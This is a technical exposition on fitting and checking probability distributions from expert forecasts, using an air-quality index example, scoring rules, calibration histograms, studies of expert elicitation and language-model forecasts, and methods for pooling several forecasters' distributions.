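Once there is a fitted curve, the analyst can work out what it implies at points the forecaster never mentioned and ask whether that sounds right. For the lognormal fitted to 20, 30 and 45, the questions could be:

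- Is the index equally likely to be below 26, between 26 and 34, or above 34?
- Would it be below 18 on about one such day in twenty?
- Would it be above 63 on about one such day in a hundred?

Gosling suggests feedback of the first kind, using the values that divide the fitted distribution into thirds. The other two questions test the tails. If the forecaster rejects an answer, they change their original numbers or add a new one, and the analyst refits the distribution.

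*Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances* (Alhussain and Oakley, 2017) describes an interviewer checking a fitted distribution with a translator. The translator was estimating his average time to translate a page of a book on creative writing from English into Arabic, and was 90% confident that it was between 30 and 40 minutes. The interviewer fitted a normal curve to this, told him that its 1st and 99th percentiles were 28 and 42 minutes, and asked whether someone with his expertise might say 20 or 50. He said no and accepted the curve.

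Next the translator estimated how much the times would vary from page to page. Assuming an average of 35 minutes, he judged that between 33% and 40% of pages would take 35 to 45 minutes. Few people can tell what such an answer implies about a standard deviation, so the interviewer told him instead that, by his estimate, the fifth quickest of 100 pages should take between 12 and 23 minutes. He thought those times were too long and lowered his percentages to between 30% and 35%. This raised the typical standard deviation from about 9 minutes to about 11.

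The translator could judge a quick page much better than a percentage, which is the main argument for feedback. But the session ended when he agreed with the curve, so it is evidence that the curve matched his beliefs, not that his beliefs were accurate. He also needed several practice rounds first. According to Alhussain and Oakley, studies tend to find that people's answers get worse as the percentiles get more extreme, although in their own experience experts can find moderate percentiles harder to judge.

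Analysts seem to skip much of this in practice. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications in which researchers questioned experts to obtain a distribution for a clinical trial. More than half used some version of SHELF, and 33 produced a distribution from a standard family. SHELF recommends comparing several families, but only one publication did so. Very few described the fitting method.

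Morgan and colleagues also report that when a family fitted badly, researchers often appeared to keep it for mathematical convenience. Some families combine with trial data through a simple formula, and researchers had sometimes picked the family before they questioned the experts. The review doesn't count these cases, which would be hard to do because so few publications describe their fitting. Some experts thought they had to give a symmetric answer because their statistics training had mostly shown them normal curves.

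### Fitting to examples instead of percentiles

Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, also uses least squares, but asks the expert to give example values and rate how plausible each one is. The program then minimises the squared differences between these ratings and the height of the fitted density at the same values. A forecaster whose beliefs matched the lognormal above would rate an index of 20 about two-thirds as plausible as 30, and 45 about three-tenths as plausible as 30. Only the ratios between ratings matter, because the program can also estimate their scale.

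The ratings are useful only if people give them accurately. Pitcan compared the method with one that ignores the ratings and picks the curve under which the examples are most probable. In simulations, the ratings improved the fit as long as their typical error was below about 60%. There are no public data on how accurately people give such ratings, so Pitcan used eleven datasets in which people had estimated the yearly deaths from up to 41 causes. The typical errors ranged from 79% to 197%, even after a correction for people's tendency to give estimates that are too close together.

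Estimating deaths from memory is probably harder than rating one's own expectations, so Pitcan treats these errors as an upper bound. But they come from group averages, and individuals would be less accurate. When Pitcan simulated experts with errors of this size, the method still found the centre of a normal distribution, but its estimates of a beta's shape stayed biased. The method would therefore help little with the air quality forecast, where the three percentiles already settle the centre and the doubt is about the shape of the tail.

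### Curves that pass through every point

Suppose the forecaster rejects the lognormal's tail and says that wildfire smoke pushes the index above 100 on about one such day in fifty. That makes 100 the 98th percentile, and none of the six fitted curves has a 98th percentile near 100. Several distribution families are flexible enough to match three or more percentiles exactly.

The two-piece normal joins the left half of one normal curve to the right half of another at the peak, m. Its density is proportional to

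exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ₁²) below m, and exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ₂²) above m

The Bank of England adopted the two-piece normal for the fan charts of its inflation forecasts because it lets forecasters show more risk on one side than on the other. Morgan and colleagues also found it in clinical trials, under the name split normal. With 20, 30 and 45 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the peak is at 24, and the standard deviation is 4.7 on the left and 14.0 on the right. The chance of an index above 50 is 4.7%. Someone who says "around 30" may be surprised by a peak at 24, although the density at 30 is 91% as high. The right side is a normal tail, which is too thin to represent the very high readings that smoke can cause.

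Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review families whose parameters are the stated percentiles themselves. One of them, the Myerson distribution, is a lognormal that the formula shifts along the scale until it passes through all three points. Its lower end follows from the three numbers:

lower end = median − ρ / (β − 1)

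Here ρ is the distance from the median up to the high percentile, and β is that distance divided by the distance from the median down to the low percentile. For 20, 30 and 45, ρ is 15 and β is 1.5, so the curve happens to start at exactly zero (30 − 30). If the forecaster had said 43 instead of 45, the curve would start at −13, and if they had said 47, it would start at 6. People who give round numbers don't distinguish between 43 and 47, but an index of 5 is possible with 43 and impossible with 47.

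Perepolkin and colleagues also describe versions with heavier tails and rank the families by tail weight. If the forecaster thinks a tail is too light, the analyst can move to the next family and keep the same three percentiles. With percentiles of 20, 30 and 45, the chance of an index above 100 rises from 0.007% to 0.15% in the first heavier version and 0.27% in the next. Both chances are still far too low if smoke is expected on one day in fifty.

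### The metalog

The metalog, which the decision analyst Thomas Keelin introduced in 2016, can match more than three points. It starts from the logistic distribution's formula for the value at cumulative probability p, which is μ + s × ln(p / (1 − p)), and lets both μ and s change with p. With L standing for ln(p / (1 − p)), the first four terms are

Q(p) = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(p − 0.5)L + a₄(p − 0.5)

Substituting each stated percentile into this formula gives a linear equation in the a's, so a computer can solve for them directly. Three percentiles need only the first three terms. For 20, 30 and 45, the solution is a₁ = 30, a₂ = 5.69 and a₃ = 2.84. The chance of an index above 50 is 5.3%, about the same as with the lognormal, and the chance of one below zero is 0.09%. Versions with a floor or a ceiling apply the same formula to a transformed index, such as its logarithm.

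The equations always have a solution, but the result isn't always a valid distribution. Q(p) has to rise with p everywhere, because a 55th percentile can't be lower than a 50th. With three terms, this holds whenever a₂ is positive and the absolute value of a₃ is no more than about 1.67 times a₂. With more terms, the condition gets complicated, and the analyst has to check the whole curve by computer.

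The smoke forecast fails the check. Adding 100 as the 98th percentile gives a₂ = 39.6 and a₄ = −186, which put the 55th percentile at 28.7, below the median of 30. Applying the formula to the logarithm of the index produces a valid distribution through all four points, but it puts 29% of the probability between 29 and 31, compared with 8% for the lognormal. The abrupt rise to 100 causes this spike around 30, which the forecaster never described.

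Extra parameters can make a curve fit a forecaster's numbers too closely. Keelin and Howard reported in 2021 that a metalog with 10 to 15 terms can match virtually any shape, which is useful for summarising thousands of measurements. But when a forecaster has given only four rough numbers, a flexible curve reproduces their roughness along with the forecaster's beliefs. In *Hybrid elicitation and quantile-parametrized likelihood* (2023), Perepolkin, Goodrich and Sahlin note that a metalog with as many terms as points passes through every point, while one with fewer terms only approximates them, and that the risk of overfitting limits how many terms to use. For most verbal forecasts, a two-parameter curve that misses each stated probability by a percentage point or two is better than an exact fit with an odd shape.

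### Mixtures for either-or outcomes

The metalog fits poorly when smoke is possible because the forecaster has two kinds of day in mind. A mixture gives each kind its own distribution, weighted by how likely that kind of day is. Suppose ordinary days have a weight of 98% and follow the lognormal for 20, 30 and 45, while smoky days have a weight of 2% and follow a lognormal with an 80% range from 100 to 200.

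The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the mixture are 20.1, 30.2 and 46.6, which are close to the forecaster's numbers. The chance of an index above 50 is 7.2%, and the chance of one above 100 is 1.8%. The chance of landing between 29 and 31 stays at 8%, so there is no spike. The mixture has five parameters, more than the metalog that failed, but the forecaster can estimate how likely smoke is and what the index would be with and without it. The weakness is that nearly all the probability above 100 comes from the 2% guess, so halving that guess would roughly halve the chance of an index above 100.

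A mixture can also have two peaks close together. The forecaster who expects an index near 23 if it is windy and near 37 if it isn't could use two normal curves with equal weights, each with a standard deviation of about 3.6. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are then 20, 30 and 40, the same as in the standard reading. A single normal curve fits those percentiles with zero error, but it gives a 48% chance of an index between 25 and 35, while the mixture gives 29%. Least squares can't detect the two peaks from these percentiles, so the analyst has to ask the forecaster about them.

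### The dispute over sea-level rise

A disagreement among climate scientists shows how much an unasked question can matter. In a 2013 study by Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall, 13 experts estimated how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be adding to sea level in 2100, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. For East Antarctica, the combined figures were −0.84, 0.22 and 7.58 millimetres a year, where a negative number means the ice sheet grows. Bamber and Aspinall fitted lognormal curves to the figures, added the three contributions and converted the rates into a total rise from 2010 to 2100, with a 95th percentile of 84 cm.

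A lognormal can't be negative, so an analyst has to shift it to start below zero. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, pointed out that nobody had asked the experts for this lowest value. They calculated the starting points that make the curves pass through all three percentiles, which is the same calculation as the Myerson formula, and got −1.02 for East Antarctica. The 95th percentile of the total rise was 117 cm with these starting points and 70 cm when they started all three curves at −3. In the second case, the fitted rates were still within the range of the experts' answers, except at the low end for West Antarctica. The lowest possible value sets how lopsided the curve is, so it has its largest effect at the high end.

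Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied that their software could fit lognormals to negative values without anyone choosing a starting point. They accepted that other distributions were possible. Their main objection, separate from the fit, was to how de Vries and van de Wal had combined the experts' answers. De Vries and van de Wal (2016), in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, replied that it was still unclear to them how the software dealt with negative values, and agreed that the choice of distribution needed more study.

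A lognormal that covers negative values has to start below zero, so the software must have set a starting point even if no person did. If it also matched all three percentiles, it would have used the same starting points as de Vries and van de Wal, since only one shifted lognormal fits three given percentiles. The gap between 84 and 117 cm would then come from some other step, perhaps how the calculation linked the three ice sheets. Comparing 70 with 117 cm is fairer, because de Vries and van de Wal calculated both and changed only the starting points.

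That 47 cm difference is large even compared with the uncertainty about the climate. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, questioned experts again and estimated 95th percentiles for 2100 of 81 cm with 2°C of warming and 178 cm with 5°C. Starting the curves in a different place therefore changed the earlier result about half as much as three more degrees of warming changed the later one.

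De Vries and van de Wal suggested that the 2013 study could also have asked the experts for the total rise by 2100 and compared their answers with the total that its curves implied.

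## How the choice affects tail probabilities, calibration and scores

An analyst who accepts 20 and 40 as the 10th and 90th percentiles can still fit any of the families to them. The table compares the results. Its last column gives the average wait for an index above 60 if someone made this forecast every day and the distribution were right.

| Distribution fitted to 20 and 40 | Chance above 50 | Chance above 60 | Average wait for a day above 60 |
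|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (17.5 to 42.5) | zero | zero | never |
| Triangular (11.9 to 48.1) | zero | zero | never |
| Normal | 0.5% | 0.006% | 45 years |
| Gamma | 1.2% | 0.10% | nearly 3 years |
| Logistic | 1.2% | 0.14% | 2 years |
| Lognormal | 1.8% | 0.27% | 1 year |
| Student's t, ν = 5 | 1.6% | 0.34% | 10 months |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 4 months |

Every row gives a 10% chance of an index above 40, so someone who only needs that probability can use whichever family is easiest. The choice matters at higher thresholds. Suppose an event organiser buys insurance that pays $10,000 if tomorrow's index passes 60. The break-even price is $0 under the triangular, 60 cents under the normal, $27 under the lognormal and $81 under the t with 3 degrees of freedom.

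Checking how often the truth falls between 20 and 40 can't show which of the eight distributions is right, because all of them put 80% in that range. A wider range doesn't necessarily help. The normal's 95% range runs from 14.7 to 45.3, and if the index really follows the lognormal, it will still fall in that range 95.1% of the time. It will fall above the range 4.1% of the time and below it 0.8% of the time, whereas the normal implies 2.5% on each side, so noticing the difference requires recording the side of each miss.

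### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule grades the whole distribution against the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper, such as one whose reward is the density at the outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes in the normal curve from 20 to 40 would expect a reward of 0.036 for reporting it, but nearly 0.051 for claiming to be almost certain of 30.

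Taking the logarithm of the density fixes this. With f as the forecast density and y as the outcome, the logarithmic score is

LogS = −ln f(y)

The logarithmic score, written so that lower is better, depends only on the forecast density at the value that occurred, so a forecaster gets no credit for putting probability on nearby values. Meteorologists call it the ignorance score, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

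The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does give that credit. With F as the forecast's cumulative probability, it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the outcome and 1 at or above it, which is the cumulative probability a perfect forecast would have given. The formula squares the gap between this curve and the forecast's cumulative probability, then integrates along the scale. The score is in index points and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

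Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give exact formulas for many families. For a normal, with z = (y − μ)/σ, the CRPS is

σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

For an outcome of 50, z is 2.563 and the score is 7.80 × (2.563 × 0.990 + 0.030 − 0.564) = 15.6. The next table shows the results of both rules for the normal and the lognormal.

| Outcome | Log score, normal | Log score, lognormal | CRPS, normal | CRPS, lognormal |
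|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.97 | 3.04 | 1.82 | 1.95 |
| 50 | 6.26 | 5.74 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| 60 | 10.36 | 7.57 | 25.6 | 26.2 |
| Average, if the index follows the lognormal | 3.51 | 3.45 | 4.52 | 4.45 |

The normal has a slightly better log score than the lognormal if the outcome is 30, but the lognormal's is better by 0.5 at 50 and by 2.8 at 60. The 2.8 difference means the lognormal's density at 60 is about 16 times the normal's.

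On the CRPS, the normal is better at all three outcomes, including the two it made very unlikely. Jordan and colleagues give another form of the formula that explains this:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and E means the average. When y lies far above nearly all the probability, the first term is almost exactly y minus the forecast's mean. The second term is about 4.4 for both curves. So at 60 the scores are roughly 60 − 30 − 4.4 and 60 − 29.3 − 4.4, and the normal gets the better score because its mean is 0.7 points higher. The size of its tail has almost no effect.

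The log score and the CRPS differ most clearly for the flat and triangular distributions. The triangular gives an outcome of 50 zero probability, so its log score is infinite, and its average stays infinite however well later forecasts do. Its CRPS is 15.8, better than the lognormal's 16.4. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that the CRPS "can at times be quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions". *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) presents the same property as an advantage, since one misguided forecast can't ruin a long record.

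If the forecasts sometimes contain typing errors, or if forecasters supply only a few percentiles, the CRPS is more practical. If people will use the forecasts to make decisions about smoke, the log score is better because it penalises a forecaster who left out the possibility of smoke.

A single outcome should not decide the choice between the distributions under either scoring rule. The last row of the table shows that if the index follows the lognormal, the lognormal has the better average on both rules, but only by 0.06 on the log score and 0.07 index points on the CRPS.

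### Calibration histograms

Scores rank forecasts but don't show what is wrong with them. To find out, an analyst can calculate the probability integral transform (PIT) for each past forecast, which is the cumulative probability the forecast gave to the value that occurred. Under the normal forecast of 20 to 40, an outcome of 30 has a PIT of 0.5 and an outcome of 40 has a PIT of 0.9.

If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the PITs should fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so the histogram should be flat. The table gives each bar's height, as a percentage of all outcomes, when the forecaster always uses the normal curve with 20 and 40 but the index follows a different distribution.

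| What the index really follows | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The normal, as forecast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A normal 1.9 times as wide | 25 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 25 |
| A normal centred on 35 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 26 |
| The lognormal with the same 20 and 40 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
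| Student's t, ν = 3, with the same 20 and 40 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

Ranges that are too narrow produce a U-shaped histogram, while ranges that are too wide produce a hump because too few outcomes reach the ends. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) illustrates both with forecasts that have three quarters and five quarters of the right spread. For a normal forecast, about 17% of outcomes fall in each end bar in the first case and about 5% in the second. A wrong centre makes the bars rise or fall steadily from one side to the other.

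Wrong skew is harder to see. In the lognormal row, the two end bars are exactly right because the forecast has the correct 10th and 90th percentiles, but the middle bars slope down from 14 to 7. Someone glancing at this histogram could easily conclude that the forecasts were centred too high. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) shows the same confusion in plots of the share of PITs below each level. When the true distribution has a longer right side than the forecast, the plots look like a mixture of wrong centre and wrong width.

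Wrong tails hardly show in a histogram with ten bars. The t distribution produces a low hump between two correct end bars, so the analyst has to divide the ends more finely to find the fault. With the t, 2.9% of outcomes fall in the top hundredth and 2.9% in the bottom hundredth, where the forecast implies 1% each. With the lognormal, 2.5% fall in the top hundredth and 0.06% in the bottom one. Some meteorologists and hydrologists instead use the residual quantile plot, which *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) recommends for making errors in the upper tail stand out.

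Chance also makes the bars uneven. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) uses the Poisson distribution to set limits on this variation, with a mean equal to the number of forecasts divided by the number of bars. With 100 forecasts and ten bars, the expected height is 10 and the 95% limits are 4 and 17. The U shape in the table, with 25 outcomes at each end, would fall outside these limits, but the lognormal's slope from 14 to 7 would stay within them. With 1,000 forecasts the limits are 81 and 120, so the lognormal's bars of 143 and 71 would fall outside them.

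A formal test can miss a wrong shape too. The Berkowitz test, which *Neural Lévy SDE for State–Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025) describes, converts each PIT to the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It then checks whether the results have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no link between one forecast and the next. If the forecaster uses the normal and the index follows the lognormal, the mean is −0.08 and the standard deviation is 1.04. The test would need hundreds of forecasts to detect the error, even though the forecaster's probability of an index above 60 is too low by a factor of 45.

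### How many forecasts reveal a wrong tail

If the index follows the lognormal, 1,000 forecasts will include on average about 2.7 days above 60, compared with 0.06 if it follows the normal. So one such day in 1,000 is good evidence against the normal, and two are close to conclusive. But 1,000 daily forecasts take two years and nine months, and even if the lognormal is right, there is a 7% chance of seeing no such day in that time. With 100 forecasts, that chance is 76%.

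Counting outcomes above a lower threshold distinguishes the two distributions with fewer forecasts. In 1,000 forecasts, the lognormal implies about 18 days above 50 and the normal about 5. Scoring every outcome takes fewer forecasts still. The average log score gap of 0.06 reaches twice its standard error after roughly 190 forecasts, partly because the two distributions also differ in the middle of the range.

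Those figures are for distinguishing a lognormal from a normal. Distinguishing a lognormal from a logistic takes many more forecasts, since 1,000 forecasts would include 2.7 days above 60 under one and 1.4 under the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The weather on successive days is also correlated, so in practice all of these comparisons need more forecasts.

Scores are not useful for judging a forecast's tails very far out. If a normal forecast is mixed with a Cauchy distribution given a one-in-a-million weight, the Cauchy part supplies almost all of the probability beyond some distance, yet the original and mixed forecasts have practically identical average scores. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) treat the general problem in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites their work when warning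 that small score differences need not mean similar tails.

Scoring only the days that turned out bad is misleading, because a forecaster who predicted 70 every day would have the best record on days above 60. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* suggests that the analyst can safely select days on which the forecast gave a high chance of smoke, since the forecaster issued it before the outcome was known.

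### A wrong shape against a wrong width

A wrong width usually does more damage and can be detected with far fewer forecasts. In the next table, the forecaster again uses the normal curve with 20 and 40, and the last two columns show how much worse the forecaster's average score is than the true distribution's.

| What the index really follows | Chance of 20 to 40 | Chance above 50 | Chance above 60 | Log score lost | CRPS lost |
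|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The normal, as forecast | 80% | 0.5% | 0.006% | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 80% | 1.8% | 0.27% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | 80% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| A normal 1.24 times as wide | 70% | 1.9% | 0.09% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A normal 1.52 times as wide | 60% | 4.6% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| A normal 1.90 times as wide | 50% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The average loss from using a normal distribution for a lognormal index is about the same as from calling a 70% range an 80% range. People are often much more overconfident than that. If only half of a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the truth, the average loss is about ten times as large, and the true chance of an index above 50 is 17 times the forecast instead of three or four times. Twenty forecasts are usually enough to reveal overconfidence of that size, because correct 80% ranges have only a 0.3% chance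 of containing ten or fewer of 20 outcomes.

The t distribution is the exception. When outcomes follow it, a normal forecast loses almost nothing on the CRPS but 0.31 per forecast on the log score, more than it loses when only 60% of its ranges contain the truth. Nearly all of the log score loss comes from rare, enormous misses, so a forecaster could go years without seeing it. Whether heavy tails matter therefore depends on what the forecast is for. The CRPS is a fair guide for someone interested in typical days, but the log score is better for someone who could be ruined by a bad day.

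These rows don't include smoke, which can take the index well past 100. Even the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom gives an index that high only a 0.07% chance.

### Economists' histograms

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each economist divides 100% among fixed intervals of growth or inflation. To compare these answers with the economists' single best guesses, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, fitted a beta distribution to each answer that used three or more intervals and a symmetric triangular distribution to each that used one or two. Most best guesses were close to the centre of the same economist's distribution, and the rest tended to be more optimistic.

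The choice of family has little effect on the centre of the distribution, because the intervals already fix the cumulative probability at several points. It matters more beyond the last interval. Suppose an economist puts 25% on inflation of 1 to 2%, 50% on 2 to 3% and 25% on 3 to 4%. A beta distribution stretched over those intervals makes inflation above 4% impossible. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) instead matches a normal distribution to each unemployment histogram, taking the mean from the interval midpoints and adding the variance of a flat distribution within each interval. For this economist's forecast, that method gives a mean of 2.5%, a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points and a 2.5% chance of inflation above 4%.

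The choice of distribution also affects the spread. If an economist puts all the probability on 2 to 3%, a triangular distribution gives a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points and a flat one gives 0.29. This matters less in the European Central Bank's version of the survey, where about 60 forecasters answer each quarter and use nearly six intervals on average, according to *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024). The paper treats the rules for turning a histogram into a mean or a spread as part of the measurement and sets them out before computing anything.

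Other researchers use more flexible families. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) uses least squares to fit a four-parameter skewed t distribution to percentiles based on the survey and on a Federal Reserve staff document. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) uses the two-piece normal. One of its fits peaks at 1.90%, with a standard deviation of 0.59 below the peak and 3.27 above it. This puts 85% of the probability above the peak, which no symmetric curve could do.

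*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, reports that the gamma distributions used in earlier surveys did not fully capture people's answers. Its procedure tries a metalog first, then a mixture of three skew-normals, and finally a shifted lognormal. This is a good reason to avoid the gamma when summarising such answers, but it doesn't show which curve is closer to the truth, since the events haven't happened.

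Outcomes give only weak guidance on which distribution to choose. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) found little evidence against a normal distribution in the survey's inflation forecasts and their errors, while Harvey and Newbold had found clearly heavy tails in individual economists' errors. Such results can easily conflict because fifty years of quarterly forecasts provide only 200 outcomes, about the number needed to tell a lognormal from a normal in the air quality example.

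### Epidemic forecasts on two scales

Epidemic forecasters have many more outcomes to work with, and they have found that the scale used for scoring can change which model scores best. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations over 92 weeks. Each forecast looked one to four weeks ahead and consisted of 23 percentiles. The paper used the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS for forecasts stated as percentiles.

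The CRPS is in the units of the quantity, so larger quantities produce larger scores. For a correct normal forecast, the expected CRPS is σ/√π. An air quality forecast of 30, plus or minus 10, has an expected score of 4.4, and a forecast of 150, plus or minus 50, has an expected score of 22, though both are equally precise in relative terms. The second counts five times as much in an average of the two. Bosse and colleagues found nearly this pattern in the COVID-19 data, where doubling the forecast median multiplied the typical score by about 1.8.

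They then added 1 to every forecast and outcome, to avoid the logarithm of zero, and took logarithms before scoring. On this scale the score measures relative error, and it hardly depended on the size of the outbreak. Models' rankings on a single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their rankings by average score changed considerably. On the plain scale, models scored worst when they predicted further growth after an epidemic had already peaked. On the logarithmic scale, missing the start of a wave while numbers were still low hurt scores more. The combined forecast of all the models ranked first on both scales.

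The shape of a forecast affects how its score on the plain scale compares with its score on the logarithmic scale. Bosse and colleagues consider two forecasters who both expect 10 cases. One uses a Poisson distribution, with a variance of 10, and the other uses a geometric distribution, with a variance of 110 and its peak at zero. On the plain scale, the geometric forecast scores better than the Poisson when the outcome is far from 10. On the logarithmic scale, it scores worse when the outcome is large, because it puts a lot of probability near zero, which is very far from a large outcome in relative terms. In the real data, a baseline model that often put substantial probability on zero did relatively worse on the logarithmic scale for the same reason.

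The log score avoids this problem, because the difference between two forecasts' log scores is the same on any scale. If 25 cases occur, the geometric forecast beats the Poisson by 5.7 points, whether the analyst works with cases or their logarithms. For the air quality forecast, the lognormal's 2.8-point lead at an index of 60 would also be the same on either scale.

The logarithm has to be applied to the forecasts and outcomes, not to the scores. Bosse and colleagues simulated outcomes for which the right σ was 1, took the logarithm of each CRPS and then averaged. A forecaster who reported a σ of 0.9 got the best average, so the altered score rewarded overconfidence. Bosse and colleagues also removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, fewer than 0.2% for each model, because these had too much influence on the averages. They advise against doing this in a real evaluation, where such forecasts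 are the ones that test the tails.

### Recent results for language models

Most tests of language models' numerical forecasts measure hit rates, as Qin and Andriushchenko did with 90% ranges, but hit rates can't show the shape of a distribution. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models for complete distributions for 178 quantities that nobody was likely to have published, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Each model had to choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and set its parameters. The instructions warned at length against the common mistake of entering the lognormal's μ on the ordinary scale instead of the log scale.

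Renda and colleagues divided each model's CRPS by the CRPS of an estimate based on five random records from the real data. A ratio above 1 means the model did worse than the estimate.

| Subject | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 3.31 | 2.50 | 3.17 | 2.42 |
| Health | 1.86 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| Company finance | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The errors were mainly in the centre and the width. Renda and colleagues counted how many true values fell in each quarter of the forecast distribution, which gives a PIT histogram with four bars. Every model had more than 25% of the true values in its lowest quarter, so all of them tended to guess too high. For company finance, the highest quarter also held too many true values, which is the U shape produced by ranges that are too narrow. Even the best models there needed three standard deviations either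 side of the mean to cover 80% of the true values, compared with 1.28 for a normal distribution. Skew can't explain this, since a lognormal has more than 80% of its probability within 1.28 standard deviations of its mean.

Asking for percentiles instead of parameters made no important difference. All of these models are well over a year old. The study didn't test the effect of changing a model's distribution family while keeping its percentiles fixed, so it can't measure the effect of shape alone.

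Newer models do much better against people than older ones did. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, which uses a form of the log score, beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and it is now far smaller than the variation from one question to the next (p = 0.935). The result combines several kinds of question, so it doesn't show whether people or programs are better at judging the tails of a numerical forecast.

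## Combining several people's distributions

Suppose a second forecaster says that tomorrow's index will be "around 60, plus or minus 20". Under the standard reading with normal curves, the first forecaster's distribution has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 7.8, and the second's has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15.6. The first 80% range ends at 40, where the second begins. Someone deciding whether to hold a school sports day outdoors needs a single distribution, and there are three common ways to get one.

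### Three pooling formulas

The linear pool averages probabilities. At each value x, it takes the cumulative probability that each person gives and averages them, with weights w that add up to 1:

F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)

The first forecaster gives a 0.5% chance of an index above 50 and the second gives 74%, so with equal weights the pool gives 37%. Its mean is the average of the two means, 45. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give its variance as

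σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The average of the two people's variances is 152, and the difference between their means adds 225, so the pool's standard deviation is 19.4, larger than either person's own. The density has a tall peak near 30 and a lower one near 60. The pool's kurtosis is about 2.5, below the normal's 3, because most of the spread comes from the distance between the centres. Pooling normal curves with the same centre and different widths would instead produce heavy tails.

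Quantile averaging, also called Vincent averaging, averages values instead. At each cumulative probability p, it takes the value that each person gives, Q(p), and averages them:

Q(p) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(p)

Averaging the 10th percentiles (20 and 40) gives 30, averaging the medians (30 and 60) gives 45, and averaging the 90th percentiles (40 and 80) gives 60. The result is a normal distribution with mean 45 and standard deviation 11.7, the average of the two standard deviations. Quantile averaging preserves the shape whenever everyone uses the same symmetric family, such as the normal or the logistic.

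The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, each raised to its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

f(x) ∝ Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ

For normal curves this gives another normal, with

1/σ² = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ² and μ = σ² Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ²

The first forecaster's standard deviation is half the second's, so the first mean gets four times the weight. The pool's mean is (4 × 30 + 60)/5 = 36, and its standard deviation is 9.9.

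| Pool, equal weights | Mean | Standard deviation | 80% range | Chance above 50 | Chance above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45 | 19.4 | 23 to 73 | 37% | 5.0% |
| Quantile averaging | 45 | 11.7 | 30 to 60 | 33% | 0.14% |
| Logarithmic | 36 | 9.9 | 23 to 49 | 8% | practically zero |

The linear pool and quantile averaging give nearly the same probability of an index above 50, but their probabilities of an index above 80 differ by a factor of 36.

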